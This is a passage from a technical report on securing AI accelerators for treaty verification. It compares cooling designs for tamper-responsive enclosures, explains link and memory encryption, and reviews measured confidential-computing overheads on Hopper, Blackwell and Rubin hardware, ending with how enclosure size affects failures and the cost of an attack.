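Nvidia's mixture of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol carries slightly less heat per litre than pure water, so cooling requires a flow of about 0.15 litres a second. Letting air warm by 20 °C instead of 10 °C would halve the airflow needed, but chips at the back of the tray would then receive hotter air.

The last row is flow × pressure / efficiency. The fans in the example use 8% of the tray's power, slightly less than the 10 to 20% that Juniper (2023), a network equipment maker, gives for air-cooled systems. Pumping water takes only about 0.5%. Water also needs less than a thousandth of the opening area, which matters even more for a sealed enclosure.

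### Air through metal foam

Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the air openings with metal-coated foam. Air can wind through the foam, but a tool has no straight path, and a radio sensor could check that the foam has kept its shape. Commercial security modules already use a simpler version of this idea. According to *Physical security of the HSM*, by the security company Entrust, the nShield module has baffles behind its vents to keep people from inserting objects.

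The foam barely affects the chip's temperature if the fans can maintain the airflow, but that takes more power. If the foam adds 250 pascals of resistance, the fans need another 250 watts, about 4% of the tray's power. A larger area of foam would slow the air and reduce the extra power needed, but most of the front and back of a dense server is already in use. Dust would also gradually block the pores, and a technician who cleaned the foam might trigger an alarm.

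Foam gives weaker protection than a solid wall because a thin, flexible tool might follow the winding path. The radio would have to detect the tool, and the system Staat and colleagues tested may be too slow. A rotating mesh also lets air through, but adds a large moving part. For existing air-cooled servers, foam is probably the most practical of these options, but a 4% power overhead is already more than Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept in typical scenarios.

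### Coolant pipes through the wall

A liquid-cooled tray needs only two small openings, one for coolant to enter and one for it to leave. If the pipes lead straight to the existing cold plates, the enclosure adds almost no thermal resistance. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a porous barrier could protect these openings too. Even if it added 10,000 pascals of pressure drop, 40 times as much as the foam in the air duct, the pump would need only 3 more watts.

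An intruder working through the inside of the pipe would still have to break through the metal of the pipe or the cold plate to reach the electronics. This would release coolant into the enclosure, which leak and pressure sensors could detect. The base of the cold plate is the most important part to monitor, since only a thin piece of metal there separates the coolant from the chip.

Military electronics already use similar plumbing. COTS Journal's *How Liquid Flow Through Modules Work Reliably in Rugged Environments* explains that in the VITA 48.4 standard, coolant circulates through a cold plate or channels in each module. Tech Briefs describes such modules for processors of up to 300 watts per slot, where the liquid never touches the circuit boards. Their pipes and seals can survive harsh conditions, but the modules handle only a quarter of the heat of a 1,200-watt accelerator and are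 not designed to detect tampering.

The owner controls the coolant supply, so a secure design must anticipate its misuse. Stopping the flow would overheat the chip within seconds, so the device should pause if this happens. Very cold coolant is a greater concern because cold memory keeps its data for longer, so the enclosure should erase its secrets if the coolant is far below its normal temperature.

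The pipes can also help with verification. A flow meter and two thermometers would show how much heat a tray gives off, and therefore how much electricity it uses. Harack and colleagues list thermal monitoring among the measurements that could help confirm the owner's declarations. Water and metal warm up slowly, which would blur most of the rapid changes that might reveal details of a model, but an inspector could still notice if a supposedly idle tray was giving off 6 kilowatts.

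### A closed loop inside the enclosure

The coolant can also stay inside the boundary. Petrie and Aarne describe a closed inner loop that passes its heat to an outer loop through a liquid-to-liquid heat exchanger at the wall. The two liquids never mix, and no pipe has to cross the boundary.

Heat only flows from the inner loop to the outer one if the inner loop is warmer. Suppose the exchanger has an area of 0.4 square metres and transfers 3,000 watts per square metre and degree. For a 6-kilowatt tray, the difference is

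6,000 / (3,000 × 0.4) = 5 °C.

A 0.1 mm polymer mesh across the whole exchanger would add another 5 °C. With outside coolant at 45 °C, the cold plates would receive liquid at 55 °C. TechRadar reported that IBM cooled a prototype supercomputer with 60 °C coolant 16 years before Nvidia's announcement, but an accelerator with little margin would have to slow down or use colder water outside. A metal wall with sensors beside it, instead of a mesh across it, would halve the 10 °C rise.

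The inner loop needs its own pump, which uses perhaps 30 watts. The bigger problem is that the pump is inside the sealed enclosure. If each pump failed once every 20 years on average, a cluster of 25,000 trays would lose 1,250 pumps a year. A spare pump in each enclosure would prevent most of the resulting downtime.

Extra plumbing may be affordable. The cooling system of a rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips costs about $50,000, according to Tom's Hardware. If a closed loop doubled that cost, it would add about 1.7% to the price of a $3 million rack, not counting any loss of speed. This increase is near the top of the range that Petrie and Aarne consider acceptable without regulation.

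### What each arrangement costs

The table shows rough estimates for a 6-kilowatt tray with 1,200-watt chips. The temperatures do not account for the thermal resistance of the ordinary cooler.

| Arrangement | Temperature added | Extra pump or fan power | Main security weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon or metal layer under the cooler | 1–2 °C soldered, 8–9 °C with paste | none | sensor must work at chip temperature |
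| Chip and cooler inside, heat leaves through the lid | at least 6 °C | none for the inner liquid | slow leaks resemble attacks |
| Air through metal foam | close to 0 °C | about 250 W | large area of winding openings |
| Coolant pipes through the wall | close to 0 °C | about 3 W with a barrier | owner controls the coolant |
| Closed inner loop | 5 °C, or 10 °C with a mesh | about 30 W | sealed pump may need repair |

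Pipes through the wall are the best choice for throughput. A closed loop is more secure against intrusion through the coolant openings, but that may not justify the added 5 to 10 °C if leak sensors can protect the pipes. The layer under the cooler is attractive for future chips because it protects the most sensitive surface while impeding cooling only slightly, but only the chip's manufacturer could realistically build it.

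### Does liquid cooling make sealing easier?

Liquid cooling removes the need for large air openings in the newest accelerators. Parker describes Nvidia's Rubin systems as entirely liquid-cooled, with no fans. Their trays have one coolant inlet, one outlet and sealed front panels, according to Business Today (2026). The cold plates also cover the NVLink switches, optical modules and power bars, according to SlashGear's *Nvidia's New Data Centers Run Way Hotter Than You'd Expect*. A manufacturer could build a security mesh around such a tray without first redesigning its cooling.

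Removing the fans should help the sensors too. In tests by Shaygan Tabar and colleagues, a single fan caused most of the radio system's false alarms. Coolant between 45 and 55 °C also provides steadier conditions than air that changes with the weather, and it is within the range Immler and colleagues tested for their capacitive cover. A mesh on the tray's wall could stay near that temperature even when the chips are much hotter. But pumps and moving coolant may also disturb the sensors.

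Older liquid-cooled systems offer only part of this advantage. They typically cool the main processors with cold plates and the supporting components with moving air, as DataCenterNews reported. Ordinary cold-plate systems capture 50 to 80% of the heat, according to *Data Center Liquid Cooling* from GSI, a German physics laboratory. A 6-kilowatt tray would still need 100 to 250 litres of air a second. Enclosures for these servers need either foam-filled vents or an internal radiator that transfers the remaining heat to the liquid.

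Air cooling becomes less realistic as power rises. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies liquid cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. If the coolant warms by 10 °C, removing that heat takes 5.4 litres of water or about 19,000 litres of air per second. To cool the rack with air alone, air would have to flow through its entire front at 50 km/h.

Any layer in the heat path also raises the chip's temperature more at higher power, because the temperature it adds depends on the heat per square millimetre. TechRadar gives 1,400 watts for a Blackwell Ultra chip, and Cyfuture AI, a cloud company, gives 2,300 watts for Rubin. On the same 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, a layer that adds 8 °C at 1,200 watts would add about 15 °C at 2,300 watts. According to Tom's Hardware, Rubin Ultra may reach 3,600 watts per package and require new cold plates, immersion or cooling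 channels embedded in the chip. Embedded channels would leave no room for a separate sensing layer under the cooler, so the boundary would have to move outwards.

Racks may also draw much more power. Nvidia's planned Kyber rack would use 600 kilowatts, according to the Russian report *Только одна стойка ускорителей Nvidia Kyber Ultra NVL576 будет потреблять 600 кВт* (2026). The rack has reportedly been delayed to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Enclosure designers therefore have some time, but an enclosure that can barely remove today's heat could be obsolete within one chip generation.

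Factory assembly could also make it easier to add an enclosure. Nvidia's DSX POD, a container with servers, cabling and cooling pipes already installed, should reach customers from early 2027, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reveals its mega DSX POD modular 'AI factory'*. The manufacturer could also seal the trays and test them for leaks before delivery, so the owner would only have to connect the coolant supply.

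### Missing measurements

There seem to be no published measurements of an accelerator's temperature or clock speed inside a tamper-responsive enclosure. Reuel and colleagues note that there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. The closest figures come from calculations for low-power security modules and from rugged military electronics. The estimates above are enough to rule out a polymer mesh on the chip, since no plausible error would bring 250 °C down to an acceptable temperature, but they are too rough to distinguish a 1% loss of speed from a 3% loss.

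A fairly simple experiment would be to run the same training job on a liquid-cooled tray before and after enclosing it, with coolant at 45 °C, and record the clock speed, chip temperature and pump power. Running the job for several weeks would also show how often changing loads, pumps and small leaks set off the tamper sensors.

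## Encrypting the data that crosses the boundary

Data, like heat, has to cross the enclosure wall. Outside the wall, an owner can attach equipment to any cable and copy or change the traffic. A copy could reveal a model's weights. Altered traffic could make a guarantee processor certify a false account of the work, or could connect accelerators that an agreement requires to stay separate. The data therefore needs encryption, which makes it unreadable without a key, and authentication, which lets the receiver detect any change.

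These measures protect data in transit, but they do not detect someone opening the chip. A processor has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it, so an intruder inside the boundary may find both the unencrypted data and the keys. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes protection only against basic physical attacks, such as a device that records traffic on the PCIe connection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, therefore calls for both encrypted links and tamper protection around the cores and memory that hold unencrypted data. Encrypting the links allows the cables to run outside the enclosure, which reduces what the tamper sensors have to cover.

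### How AES-GCM works

AES-GCM, the method Nvidia uses, encrypts and authenticates with a single secret key. Its main component, AES, scrambles a 16-byte block in a way that only someone with the key can reproduce. The sender applies AES to a series of counter values instead of the message itself. The results form a key stream, which the sender combines with the message P, block by block, to get the encrypted message C:

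Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(key, nonce, i).

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which flips a bit of the message wherever the key stream contains a 1. The receiver generates the same key stream and flips the same bits back.

The key stream does not depend on the message, so a circuit can compute it before the data arrives. Encryption then takes only the XOR, which adds almost no delay. Each block is also independent of the others, so many circuits can work in parallel.

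The nonce is a number that the sender may use only once with each key. If two messages used the same key and nonce, an eavesdropper could combine them to cancel out the key stream, and could also learn enough to forge messages. Nvidia's nonce has 96 bits and changes with every message, and the software replaces the key before the nonces run out.

Authentication needs the data. The sender treats the *n* encrypted blocks as coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at a secret value *H* derived from the key, and hides the result with one more block of key stream:

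tag = C₁Hⁿ⁺¹ + C₂Hⁿ + … + CₙH² + LH + mask,

where L encodes the length of the message. (The additions and multiplications follow the rules of a finite field, in which addition is XOR.) The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Both ends also count messages, so an old message that somebody sends again fails the check.

The sender can't finish computing the authentication tag until it has processed the last block of data. It can send the data immediately and the tag slightly later, but a receiver that starts computing on the data before checking the tag may have to discard the result. Tags also use bandwidth. A 16-byte tag adds 6% to a 256-byte packet, but only 0.4% to a 4,096-byte one.

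### An interlock on the data path

Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component that all of an accelerator's data and instructions must pass through. The guarantee processor can read the traffic in the interlock's buffer and block it. This traffic is harder to falsify than a sensor reading elsewhere on the board, because the accelerator needs the real data to do its work. The interlock's designers can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so they need fewer of the manufacturer's trade secrets.

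Petrie and Aarne consider putting the interlock on the processor's silicon, on a separate piece of silicon beside it, in the HBM, or in a network device. The drawback of an interlock is speed. On an H100, one between the processor and HBM would have to handle more than 20 times as much traffic as one on the way to the scale-out network. In a simpler version, existing circuits do the encryption and the guarantee processor only reads the buffer.

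The network interface card is the most promising choice for existing servers. Modern cards can encrypt up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second and contain programmable processors. They are also replaceable, and Amazon already fits its own cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. Amazon's Nitro system uses the network card as a security boundary between customers. However, large cloud companies manage their networks with their own hardware and software, which would be costly to replace.

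Traffic on scale-up links bypasses the network card, so the accelerators on those links need either a shared enclosure or encryption of their own. The network cards may also need to be faster. Nvidia's DOCA software encrypts at up to 800 gigabits per second on Vera Rubin racks, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. That is half the network bandwidth Nvidia provides for each Rubin GPU.

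The card also conflicts with today's confidential computing. A network card normally reads GPU memory directly, but Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go through the host processor, as Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. A newer standard, TDISP, would include network cards and GPUs in the protected environment so that data could skip the host processor, but the system Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

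### Setting up keys for a cluster

Accelerators in a cluster need keys before they can exchange encrypted data. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure in seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor derives its own list of recipients from this declaration.
3. It obtains the recipients' public keys, either from an outside authority that has to approve the connections or from a table stored locally.
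4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it out.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and, if the rules require it, check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

Each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients because AI workloads often send the same data to many devices. If 1,000 devices all communicate with each other, they need only 1,000 session keys, whereas a separate key for each direction between each pair would require 999,000. But any recipient could use the sender's key to forge messages from the sender. To limit forgery, the sender can occasionally sign a summary of its recent traffic with its private key, which no recipient has.

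An authority that approves connections can also limit the size of a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish a fixed set of chips that can communicate only with each other from an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips. A fixed set makes repairs difficult. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 29,000 failures a year. If every failure required a new chip, the set would change about 80 times a day.

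Both methods depend on physical protection. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could pass averaged training results between clusters that are supposed to be separate. The owner would then have to tamper with far fewer chips than if every chip had its own limit.

In commercial confidential computing, the customer's virtual machine agrees on a key with the GPU, and no outside party controls the keys. Under a treaty, one state may be both customer and operator, so the guarantee processors would have to hold the keys instead.

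### How many operations encryption takes

Petrie and Aarne estimate the work at about 75 operations per byte. AES with a 256-bit key scrambles each block in 14 rounds of about four operations per byte, which they round to 50 operations in total, and authentication takes about half as many again. The share of the chip's capacity is then

share = bandwidth × 75 / operations per second.

Encrypting an H100's 900 GB/s of scale-up traffic would therefore use 3.4% of its 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. (Their printed formula for PCIe repeats the HBM bandwidth by mistake, but the 0.5% they give is right for 128 GB/s.)

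Nvidia lists Rubin's HBM bandwidth as 22 TB/s and its scale-up bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s. Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt site work out to 17.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second per GPU.

| Path | H100 bandwidth | Share of H100's operations | Rubin bandwidth | Share of Rubin's operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 11% | 22,000 GB/s | 9% |
| Scale-up link | 900 GB/s | 3% | 3,600 GB/s | 1.5% |
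| Towards the scale-out network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 400 GB/s | 0.2% |

The shares are smaller for Rubin because its computing speed has grown more than its bandwidth. Using the chip's faster four-bit rate would make them smaller still, but would make the comparison with the H100 unfair.

These percentages are only a rough guide because most of an accelerator's operations come from circuits that multiply matrices and cannot run AES. The H100's general-purpose circuits reach 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, and encrypting the scale-up traffic at 75 operations per byte would use all of them. Handling four bytes in each operation would help, but software encryption would still use a large part of the chip's capacity.

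Dedicated AES circuits take up silicon and power, but they leave the matrix circuits free. One that finishes a 16-byte block per clock cycle at 1.75 GHz can encrypt 28 GB/s. The H100's scale-up links would need about 32 such circuits, Rubin's about 130, and Rubin's HBM nearly 800.

For a 700-watt H100, Petrie and Aarne's method implies that encryption takes about 27 picojoules per byte. If a dedicated circuit needed 5 picojoules per byte, encrypting all of Rubin's HBM traffic would take 110 watts, nearly 5% of the 2,300 watts reported for the chip. Encrypting its scale-up traffic would take only 18 watts. The 5-picojoule figure is an assumption, but the comparison shows why encrypting links is much more attractive than encrypting memory.

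The H100 has AES-GCM circuits for PCIe but not for NVLink. Blackwell added them for NVLink, so its measured losses come mainly from effects that the operations-per-byte estimate leaves out.

### Measured losses on a single chip

In Nvidia's confidential mode, the GPU cannot read the host processor's protected memory, so the host encrypts data into a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports speeds of 4 to 11 GB/s on this path for a Blackwell B300, compared with 56 GB/s in normal mode. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one host processor core encrypts data for each GPU at a time. At 10 GB/s, filling an H100's 80 GB of memory takes 8 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds at 56 GB/s.

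The delay matters little if the model stays in GPU memory. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, reported a loss below 7% for most typical language-model queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on one H100. Throughput fell by 15% for Mistral-7B at 10 requests a second, and by 17% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters at 5 requests a second. (The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, confidential figure.) The confidential Qwen3 server also reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40. Wang and colleagues did not measure where the time went, so the difference from the earlier Hopper results could come from the serving software as much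 as from encryption.

Confidential mode reduces throughput far more when a GPU loads models repeatedly. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) swapped several models in and out of one H100. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31 to 41%.

Software made an even bigger difference on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on a single B200 with an unmodified version of SGLang, a program for serving language models. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 34% with 16 simultaneous requests and 39% with 64. After generating each token (a word or part of one), the GPU sends it to the host. The host normally prepares the next step during this transfer, but in confidential mode it had to wait for the transfer to finish. A modified version of SGLang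 handed the transfer to a separate worker, and a 72-billion-parameter model then lost less than 1% of its throughput with up to 32 requests. With very long inputs and outputs, throughput still fell by up to 6.5%.

### Measured losses across several chips

Splitting a job between chips adds traffic that confidential mode must also protect. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) examined four GPUs that each trained a copy of the model and shared their results. Every message that left a chip package was encrypted. Training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an older language model.

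The GPUs combined their results in a ring, where *N* GPUs need 2(*N* − 1) successive transfers, each with its own encryption and checks. Eight GPUs, for example, need fourteen transfers. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times, still a 67% loss of throughput. Confidential training with this pattern is therefore impractical without faster encrypted links.

Hopper's later multi-GPU mode avoids much of the problem by leaving NVLink unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts NVLink between up to eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that this encryption reduced the speed of direct copies by 11 to 12%, and of copies made by the GPU's computing cores by 18%. The bandwidth of an all-reduce, the operation that adds up results from all chips, fell from 185 to 156 GB/s. They call this a 10% loss, but it is 16%. Small messages took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

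They then trained a 41-billion-parameter dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) on eight B200s. Each step took 13% longer with 16-bit numbers, a throughput loss of 12%. With 8-bit numbers, steps took 24% longer, a loss of 19%.

Verma and Drean measured higher throughput losses. On eight B300s, throughput fell 21% when fine-tuning all of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and 30% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. On eight H200s, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model lost 18% with full fine-tuning and 32% with LoRA. LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same communication, so the overhead takes up a larger share of each step.

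Inference can lose much less throughput. With 32 simultaneous requests and typical answers of about 2,000 tokens, Asad and Grunseid's tuned system lost about 3% when it split the 229-billion-parameter MiniMax-M2.7 across eight B200s, and 1.5% on four. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight chips rose to 14%. Reading the prompt requires a large exchange between chips, which makes up more of the total work when the answer is short.

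Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance. Its table for a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters on a B300 server shows losses of 1.0 to 7.5%, averaging 3.9%. Only two of the fourteen configurations reach 98%.

| Measured by | Chips | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Hopper | inference, most typical queries | below 7% |
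| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B, 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | inference with model swapping | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests, unmodified software | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, up to 32 requests, modified software | below 1% |
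| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, long answers | 3% |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests | 1–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Kimi K2.6, 1 request, unmodified software | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Kimi K2.6, 32 requests, unmodified software | 30% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | training, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 12% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | full fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B | 21% |

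Nvidia's figures warrant the most caution because it sells the hardware, although Asad and Grunseid found similar results for tuned inference. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference, yet they reported some of the highest losses on Blackwell. They generally ran each test only once per mode, and single runs can be unreliable. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss that shrank to 2% after they restarted the machine.

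According to VentureBeat, Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every data path in a rack of 72 GPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance comparable to that of unencrypted models, but there seem to be no published measurements to support this.

### Why the losses differ so much

Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. The extra time comes from communication, and its effect depends on how much other work each step contains:

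loss = extra time / (normal time + extra time).

Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the host to a single B200 took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands to generate the next token for each of eight requests. The delays added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51, which cut throughput by 34%. If the step had normally taken 22 milliseconds, the same delay would have cut throughput by only 9%. Recording the whole sequence of commands once and starting it with a single command removes most of the delay.

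Each small exchange between GPUs also adds a fixed delay, which Verma and Drean measured at 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell. A model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer would take about 2 milliseconds longer per token. They found nearly the same delay on Hopper, whose NVLink traffic is unencrypted, so the encryption circuits cannot be the main cause. They suspect preparatory work in Nvidia's firmware, which outsiders cannot inspect.

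Tuned software seems to hide much of this delay. Asad and Grunseid measured no clear loss for MiniMax on eight GPUs with one to eight simultaneous requests, where a fixed delay should have the most effect. The loss rose to about 5% with 64 requests, as traffic between the chips grew.

The researchers attribute the loss of training throughput entirely to encrypted communication, but lower bandwidth alone does not explain it. If all-reduce bandwidth falls from 185 to 156 GB/s, each exchange takes 19% longer. Even if a training step consisted entirely of exchanges, it would take only 19% longer, but the 8-bit steps took 24% longer. Fixed delays and the loss of in-network computation are likely causes, and better firmware or switches might reduce both.

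Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a 4.8% loss of throughput if regulation required it, and a 16.7% loss with high-level support. Tuned inference mostly stays within 4.8%, but training on eight Blackwell chips loses more than that, and some training results exceed even 16.7%.

Large training runs could lose more throughput than these tests measured, because none of the tests covered traffic between servers. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model is split across the eight GPUs of each server, and the servers combine their 16-bit results after every step. Each GPU has to send about 35 GB, which takes 0.7 seconds at 50 GB/s and 3.5 seconds through a 10 GB/s bounce buffer. If none of the transfer overlapped with computation, the extra 2.8 seconds would make a 20-second step 14% longer. Direct encrypted access for network cards is therefore important for large-scale confidential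 training.

### Encrypting and checking memory

The tests above provide little evidence about the overhead of encrypting HBM. Verma and Drean state that Nvidia's confidential mode leaves HBM unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell, and *CloakLM* reports the same. The best available figures are therefore the rough estimates that encryption would use 11% of an H100's operations and 9% of Rubin's, or a smaller share of power with dedicated circuits.

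With counter-based encryption, a processor that has the counter for a block can compute the key stream while the memory is still fetching the data, so decryption adds little delay. Petrie and Aarne also suggest changing GPU programs to encrypt data before writing it to HBM. This would need no new circuits, but the encryption would compete with the model for the GPU's general-purpose circuits, and the programs would need a safe way to receive keys.

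Integrity checking could reduce throughput more than encryption does. A 16-byte tag for every 64 bytes adds 25% to memory traffic, which reduces useful bandwidth by a fifth. Memory bandwidth often limits the speed of text generation, which could therefore fall by nearly as much. One tag per 4,096 bytes adds only 0.4%, but changing a few bytes then means reading and checking the whole block. Large AI models mostly read memory in long stretches, so bigger blocks suit them better.

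Checking the tag alone also does not detect an old block that someone has put back with its old, valid tag. The two ends of a link can detect this by counting messages, but memory cannot keep a trustworthy count. A 4-byte counter for every 64-byte block in Rubin's 288 GB of HBM would take 18 GB, far too much to store on the processor. The counters would have to go into HBM and be protected themselves, which requires more reads. Inference is easier to protect because the weights do not change while the model is running, so one counter can cover all of them.

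An enclosure around the whole package could protect the processor and HBM together without encryption, and so without reducing memory bandwidth, provided that it detects an intruder before the memory's contents are exposed.

### Switches that add numbers

Some network switches save bandwidth by adding up results from several accelerators as they pass through. When *N* accelerators add up their results in a ring instead, each has to send 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of its results, or 1.75 times for eight accelerators. If the switch does the adding, each accelerator sends its results only once and has less arithmetic to do.

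A switch cannot add numbers that AES-GCM has encrypted. It has to decrypt them, add them and encrypt the total, so it needs the keys and its own physical protection. Petrie and Aarne would make such switches full members of the encrypted cluster. If all the scale-up traffic in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs passed through them at full speed, the switches would have to handle 259 TB/s. At 28 GB/s per AES circuit, that would take more than 9,000 circuits across the rack.

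The alternative is to keep the switch outside the trusted area and give up having it do the addition. According to Verma and Drean, Nvidia's confidential mode does this on Blackwell, whereas on Hopper the switch is trusted and can read the traffic. This helps explain why Hopper sometimes loses less throughput than Blackwell. Some GPU programs that rely on the switch also fall back to slower versions, although Nvidia has modified SGLang to avoid this in one important case.

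### Checking a random sample of the traffic

If an interlock is too slow to encrypt everything, it can authenticate a random sample of blocks instead. In Petrie and Aarne's proposal, two devices privately agree on a random seed that determines which blocks carry genuine tags. The other blocks carry random numbers that look the same to an outsider. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine tags, so even someone with a compromised guarantee processor cannot be sure which blocks the receiver will check.

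The encryption circuits have to run all the time, because otherwise their power use might show which blocks matter. After finding a false tag, the system should wait an unpredictable time before slowing the accelerator, because an immediate reaction would let an attacker test which changes go unnoticed.

If the receiver checks 1% of blocks, it has a 95% chance of noticing when someone has altered 300 of them. Three hundred blocks of 4,096 bytes total 1.2 megabytes, which an H100's scale-up links carry in a few microseconds. The receiver would therefore almost certainly notice if someone falsified a large share of the traffic in a training run.

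A single altered block still has a 99% chance of going undetected. Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating the most important messages, such as counts of completed operations. O'Gara and colleagues also regard occasional authentication as a less secure fallback for chips that lack the necessary encryption hardware.

The method leaves all data readable, so it does not stop someone from copying a model's weights from a cable. It could be useful for checking declared workloads on older accelerators, where the main concern is false reports and the owner of the hardware also owns the model.

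## How much hardware to put in one enclosure: chip, board, tray, rack or hall

Putting more hardware inside one enclosure keeps more of the fast links inside, which reduces the throughput lost to encrypting them. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures around a single chip, a circuit board, several accelerators in a tray, a whole rack, and an entire data centre. But a larger enclosure contains more parts that will fail, and a technician can't replace them without opening it.

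### What each size keeps inside

The smallest enclosure that protects the model's weights surrounds one package, which contains the processor and its HBM. Traffic between the two stays inside, but the scale-up link and the connection to the scale-out network leave the package and need encryption. An enclosure around the circuit board also contains the power regulators and has room for a guarantee processor, but it doesn't bring any more fast links inside.

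A tray in one of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks typically holds four accelerators. Sealing the tray saves almost no encryption, because the accelerators' scale-up traffic goes through switches elsewhere in the rack. Sealing an older-style server saves more, because the switches are in the same box. Supermicro's *Secure AI* describes such a server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs, each with a 1.8 TB/s NVLink connection, so an enclosure around it would keep up to 14.4 TB/s of traffic inside.

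A rack enclosure holds 72 accelerators and the NVLink connections between them, which total 130 TB/s. Only the scale-out network then needs encryption, which network cards can already provide. An enclosure around the whole hall contains that network too.

The table compares the five sizes. The wall areas are rough estimates from typical dimensions.

| Enclosure | Accelerators exposed by one breach | Traffic to encrypt | Wall area | Cooling | Repair | Time to deployment |
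|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | scale-up and scale-out | 0.015 m² | hardest, if the sensor lies under the cooler | swap the package | 3.7–7.9 years |
| Board | 1 or 2 | scale-up and scale-out | 0.2 m² | small coolant pipes | swap the board | 2–4 years |
| Tray | 4 | scale-up and scale-out | 0.8 m² | small coolant pipes | swap the tray | 2–4 years |
| Rack | 72 | scale-out | 9 m² | large coolant pipes | open it or include spares | 2–4 years |
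| Hall | thousands | traffic leaving the building | thousands of m² | unchanged | technicians work inside | soonest, in existing buildings |

A single enclosure around a rack of 18 trays would need 9 square metres of security mesh, compared with about 14 if each tray had its own enclosure. But an intruder needs only one weak point in those 9 square metres, and the rack enclosure needs bigger openings for power, coolant and cables.

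Larger enclosures also reduce the number of false alarms if the rate per enclosure stays the same. At one false alarm per 100 enclosure-years, a training cluster of 100,000 accelerators in 1,389 sealed racks would have about 14 a year. If each one stopped the whole cluster for 30 minutes, the cluster would lose 0.08% of the year, compared with 5.7% if each accelerator had its own enclosure. A rack needs more sensors than a chip, so its rate would probably be higher, but even at ten times the rate the cluster would lose only 0.8%. Larger enclosures don't have this advantage if the tamper response is destructive, because each false alarm would destroy all 72 accelerators in a rack.

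The main security drawback of a larger enclosure is that a single breach exposes everything inside. Suppose an attacker must spend $1 million to defeat one enclosure without setting off its tamper response. The attacker pays $1 million per accelerator if each has its own enclosure, $250,000 with trays of four, and about $14,000 with racks of 72. If a rack costs $3 million, its accelerators cost about $42,000 each, so removing the restrictions would add only about a third to their price. A rack enclosure would have to be 72 times as expensive to defeat as a chip enclosure to give the same protection per accelerator.

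### How often something breaks

If 5% of accelerators fail in a year, independently of each other, the chance that an enclosure with *n* accelerators needs opening within the year is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing within a year and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in an enclosure is 19% with four accelerators and 98% with 72. A sealed rack of 72 would have its first failure after about three months on average.

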